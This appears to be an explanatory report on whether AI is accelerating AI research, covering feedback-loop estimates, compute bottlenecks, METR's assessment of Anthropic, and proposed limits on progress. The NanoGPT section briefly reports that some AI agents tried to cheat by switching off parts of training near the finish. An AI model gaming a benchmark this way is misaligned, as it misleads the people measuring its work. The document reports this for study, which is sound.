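They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later said that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold. If r is 1, progress on fixed hardware would gradually slow.

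Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback loop even weaker. Their estimate of the points gained per doubling may also be too high. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a tenfold increase in compute added about 8 points, roughly half as many as their estimate implies. At that rate, the threshold would be about 29% a point.

But the gain per point is probably rising. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent gain per point could therefore be more than 15%, even if the average over 16 points is lower. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

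Tadepalli distinguishes two ways better AI can speed up research. More efficient models let the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable models take over tasks that only people could do before. If the slowest tasks limit research progress, sustained acceleration depends mainly on how fast AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

### Why methods could slow with compute

Researchers need compute to test ideas for better methods. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. In their main model, extra researchers can do this easily. In an alternative model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, extra researchers can hardly make up for the shortage at all. The data on research compute and wages are too poor to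 settle which model is right.

If the alternative model is right, a halt in compute growth would soon slow efficiency gains. Suppose the annual amount of experimentation has tripled each year and then stays constant, with r at 1. The cumulative total keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.1 in the first year after the halt, 1.5 in the second and 1.3 in the third. In the tenth year, it would grow by only about 10%. Adding AI researchers wouldn't help unless they chose better experiments or learned more from each one.

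Methods whose savings grow with the size of the training run make the problem worse, because developers would need larger runs to get the full benefit of a new one. But researchers may have found so many such methods because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the existing scale.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test, and progress then slows until AI can improve the other parts.

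A shortage of data could similarly hold back progress, since even a better algorithm needs data to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that such shortages would slow a software feedback loop but not stop it.

### How efficient learning could become

Efficiency also can't rise forever, because learning any task takes some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows where that limit is, but the way people learn shows that much greater efficiency is possible. Dwarkesh Patel calculates in *The sample efficiency black hole* that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, or 74,000 times as many. The rough estimate that models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people comes from this comparison.

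That ratio compares amounts of data, while algorithmic efficiency concerns compute. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 years. Training Grok 4 took about 900 times as much compute. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, so the true multiple could be far higher or lower.

If methods improve 3x a year, they would close a 900-fold gap in about 6 years and a 100,000-fold gap in about 10. Neither figure is a firm limit on efficiency gains. The token count leaves out that children also learn from sight and touch, and that evolution prepared their brains for learning. On the other hand, a leading model knows far more facts than any person, and software may eventually learn more efficiently than a brain.

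Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI can automate AI research, efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a ceiling. Even the low end allows 20 more doublings. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, all 20 would take less than three and a half years, so the ceiling wouldn't prevent a very large jump if the feedback loop were strong.

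### AI's growing share of research work

Anthropic has published some of the strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged as of May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

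Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the increase in code still implies that the average researcher's output more than doubled, if the code is as good and concise as before. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

Claude is particularly good at improving something when it can measure the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

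Judging what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done instead. In 64% of cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers' in general, because Anthropic chose moments when they had made poor decisions.

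### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested whether such gains had sped up progress for the company as a whole. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

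METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

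METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, methods must have improved much faster than before. If index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace squares the annual growth factor, so 15x a year becomes 225x. With training compute still growing 5x a year, the gain from methods would have to rise from 3x to 45x a year. Even if Anthropic's training compute hadn't grown at all before or after the acceleration, the gain from methods would have to rise from 3x to 9x a year.

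Such large jumps suggest that the index may exaggerate the general improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

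80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reports that Toby Ord reaches the same figure of 1.4 by a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and Ord argues that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic let it publish. Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

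METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic's pace would have risen by about 20% without AI, instead of doubling. The timing supports a large role for AI, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR thinks that other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

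In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If the answers were roughly right, a 12-fold gain for individuals only about doubled the company's pace, so something else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, must be limiting it.

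METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding also concerns a company whose compute is still growing, so it is weak evidence of how methods would improve on a fixed stock of chips.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Economists would need this information to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

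METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's risk policy sets a threshold of two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, the company said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

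Few forecasters expected growth in effective compute to speed up this much. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. A doubling of the rate at one company is well short of a tripling, but it happened more than two years before the deadline.

### OpenAI and the NanoGPT test

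OpenAI attributes a smaller part of its own 2026 acceleration to automation, but says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts could both be right, because OpenAI was explaining a fall in pretraining loss, while METR measured performance on tasks, which also reflects reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also have gained more from coding agents than OpenAI.

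Pachocki thinks AI could suddenly produce many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He concedes that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. But researchers in the field have missed simple ideas for years, so an AI model might find many of them quickly.

A test using the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that agents working alone had not reached that point by mid-2026. METR (2026) compared the cost of improvements made by people and by AI agents. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget above which people become more cost-effective than the agent.

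According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make training 1% faster, mostly because many of the ideas they try fail. METR gave several AI models up to $10,000 each for compute and running costs, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas to be usable, though many weren't very original. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of training just before the finish.

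The contest also shows how quickly returns can fall. Its 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. METR estimates that the human effort cost about $250,000 in total, or roughly $700 for each 1% gain. The next 1% now costs more than three times that. The code that agents started with on Anthropic's speed-up task had much more room for improvement, which may be why they made it 52 times as fast.

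METR tested only older models, and they worked without human help. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 might do considerably better, and researchers usually decide when to use an agent. The test is good evidence that the older models couldn't sustain progress alone, but it doesn't measure how much AI was helping researchers at Anthropic.

### Deliberate limits on AI progress

Developers or governments could also choose to slow progress. On September 12, 2026, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow AI improvement so that safety measures could catch up (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Anthropic's commitment to "pacing the frontier" includes allowing outside evaluators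 to work inside the company.

A voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. In a joint statement reprinted by Jack Clark of Anthropic, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence warned that companies and countries are under strong pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and argued that society may need the option to buy time.

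In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought.

Developers could get around a limit on training compute by finding better methods, but they couldn't get around a limit on loss this way, because loss depends on effective compute. A limit on loss would restrict only how good a pretrained model could be, not how many copies a developer could run. Developers could still use better methods to make models at the limit need less compute, so the number of AI workers could keep growing fast.

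In December, Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and that it is easy to game. Developers could, for example, change their training data to make a model do better or worse on a particular test without changing its general ability much. Pachocki acknowledges in his proposal that loss doesn't reflect gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

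Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning is especially serious. Ivanov estimates that about half of the recent improvement in open-weight reasoning models came at a fixed pretraining loss. If that also holds for the leading developers, a limit on pretraining loss alone could leave about half of their progress unrestricted, and they would have a strong reason to move more compute and researchers into work the limit doesn't cover.
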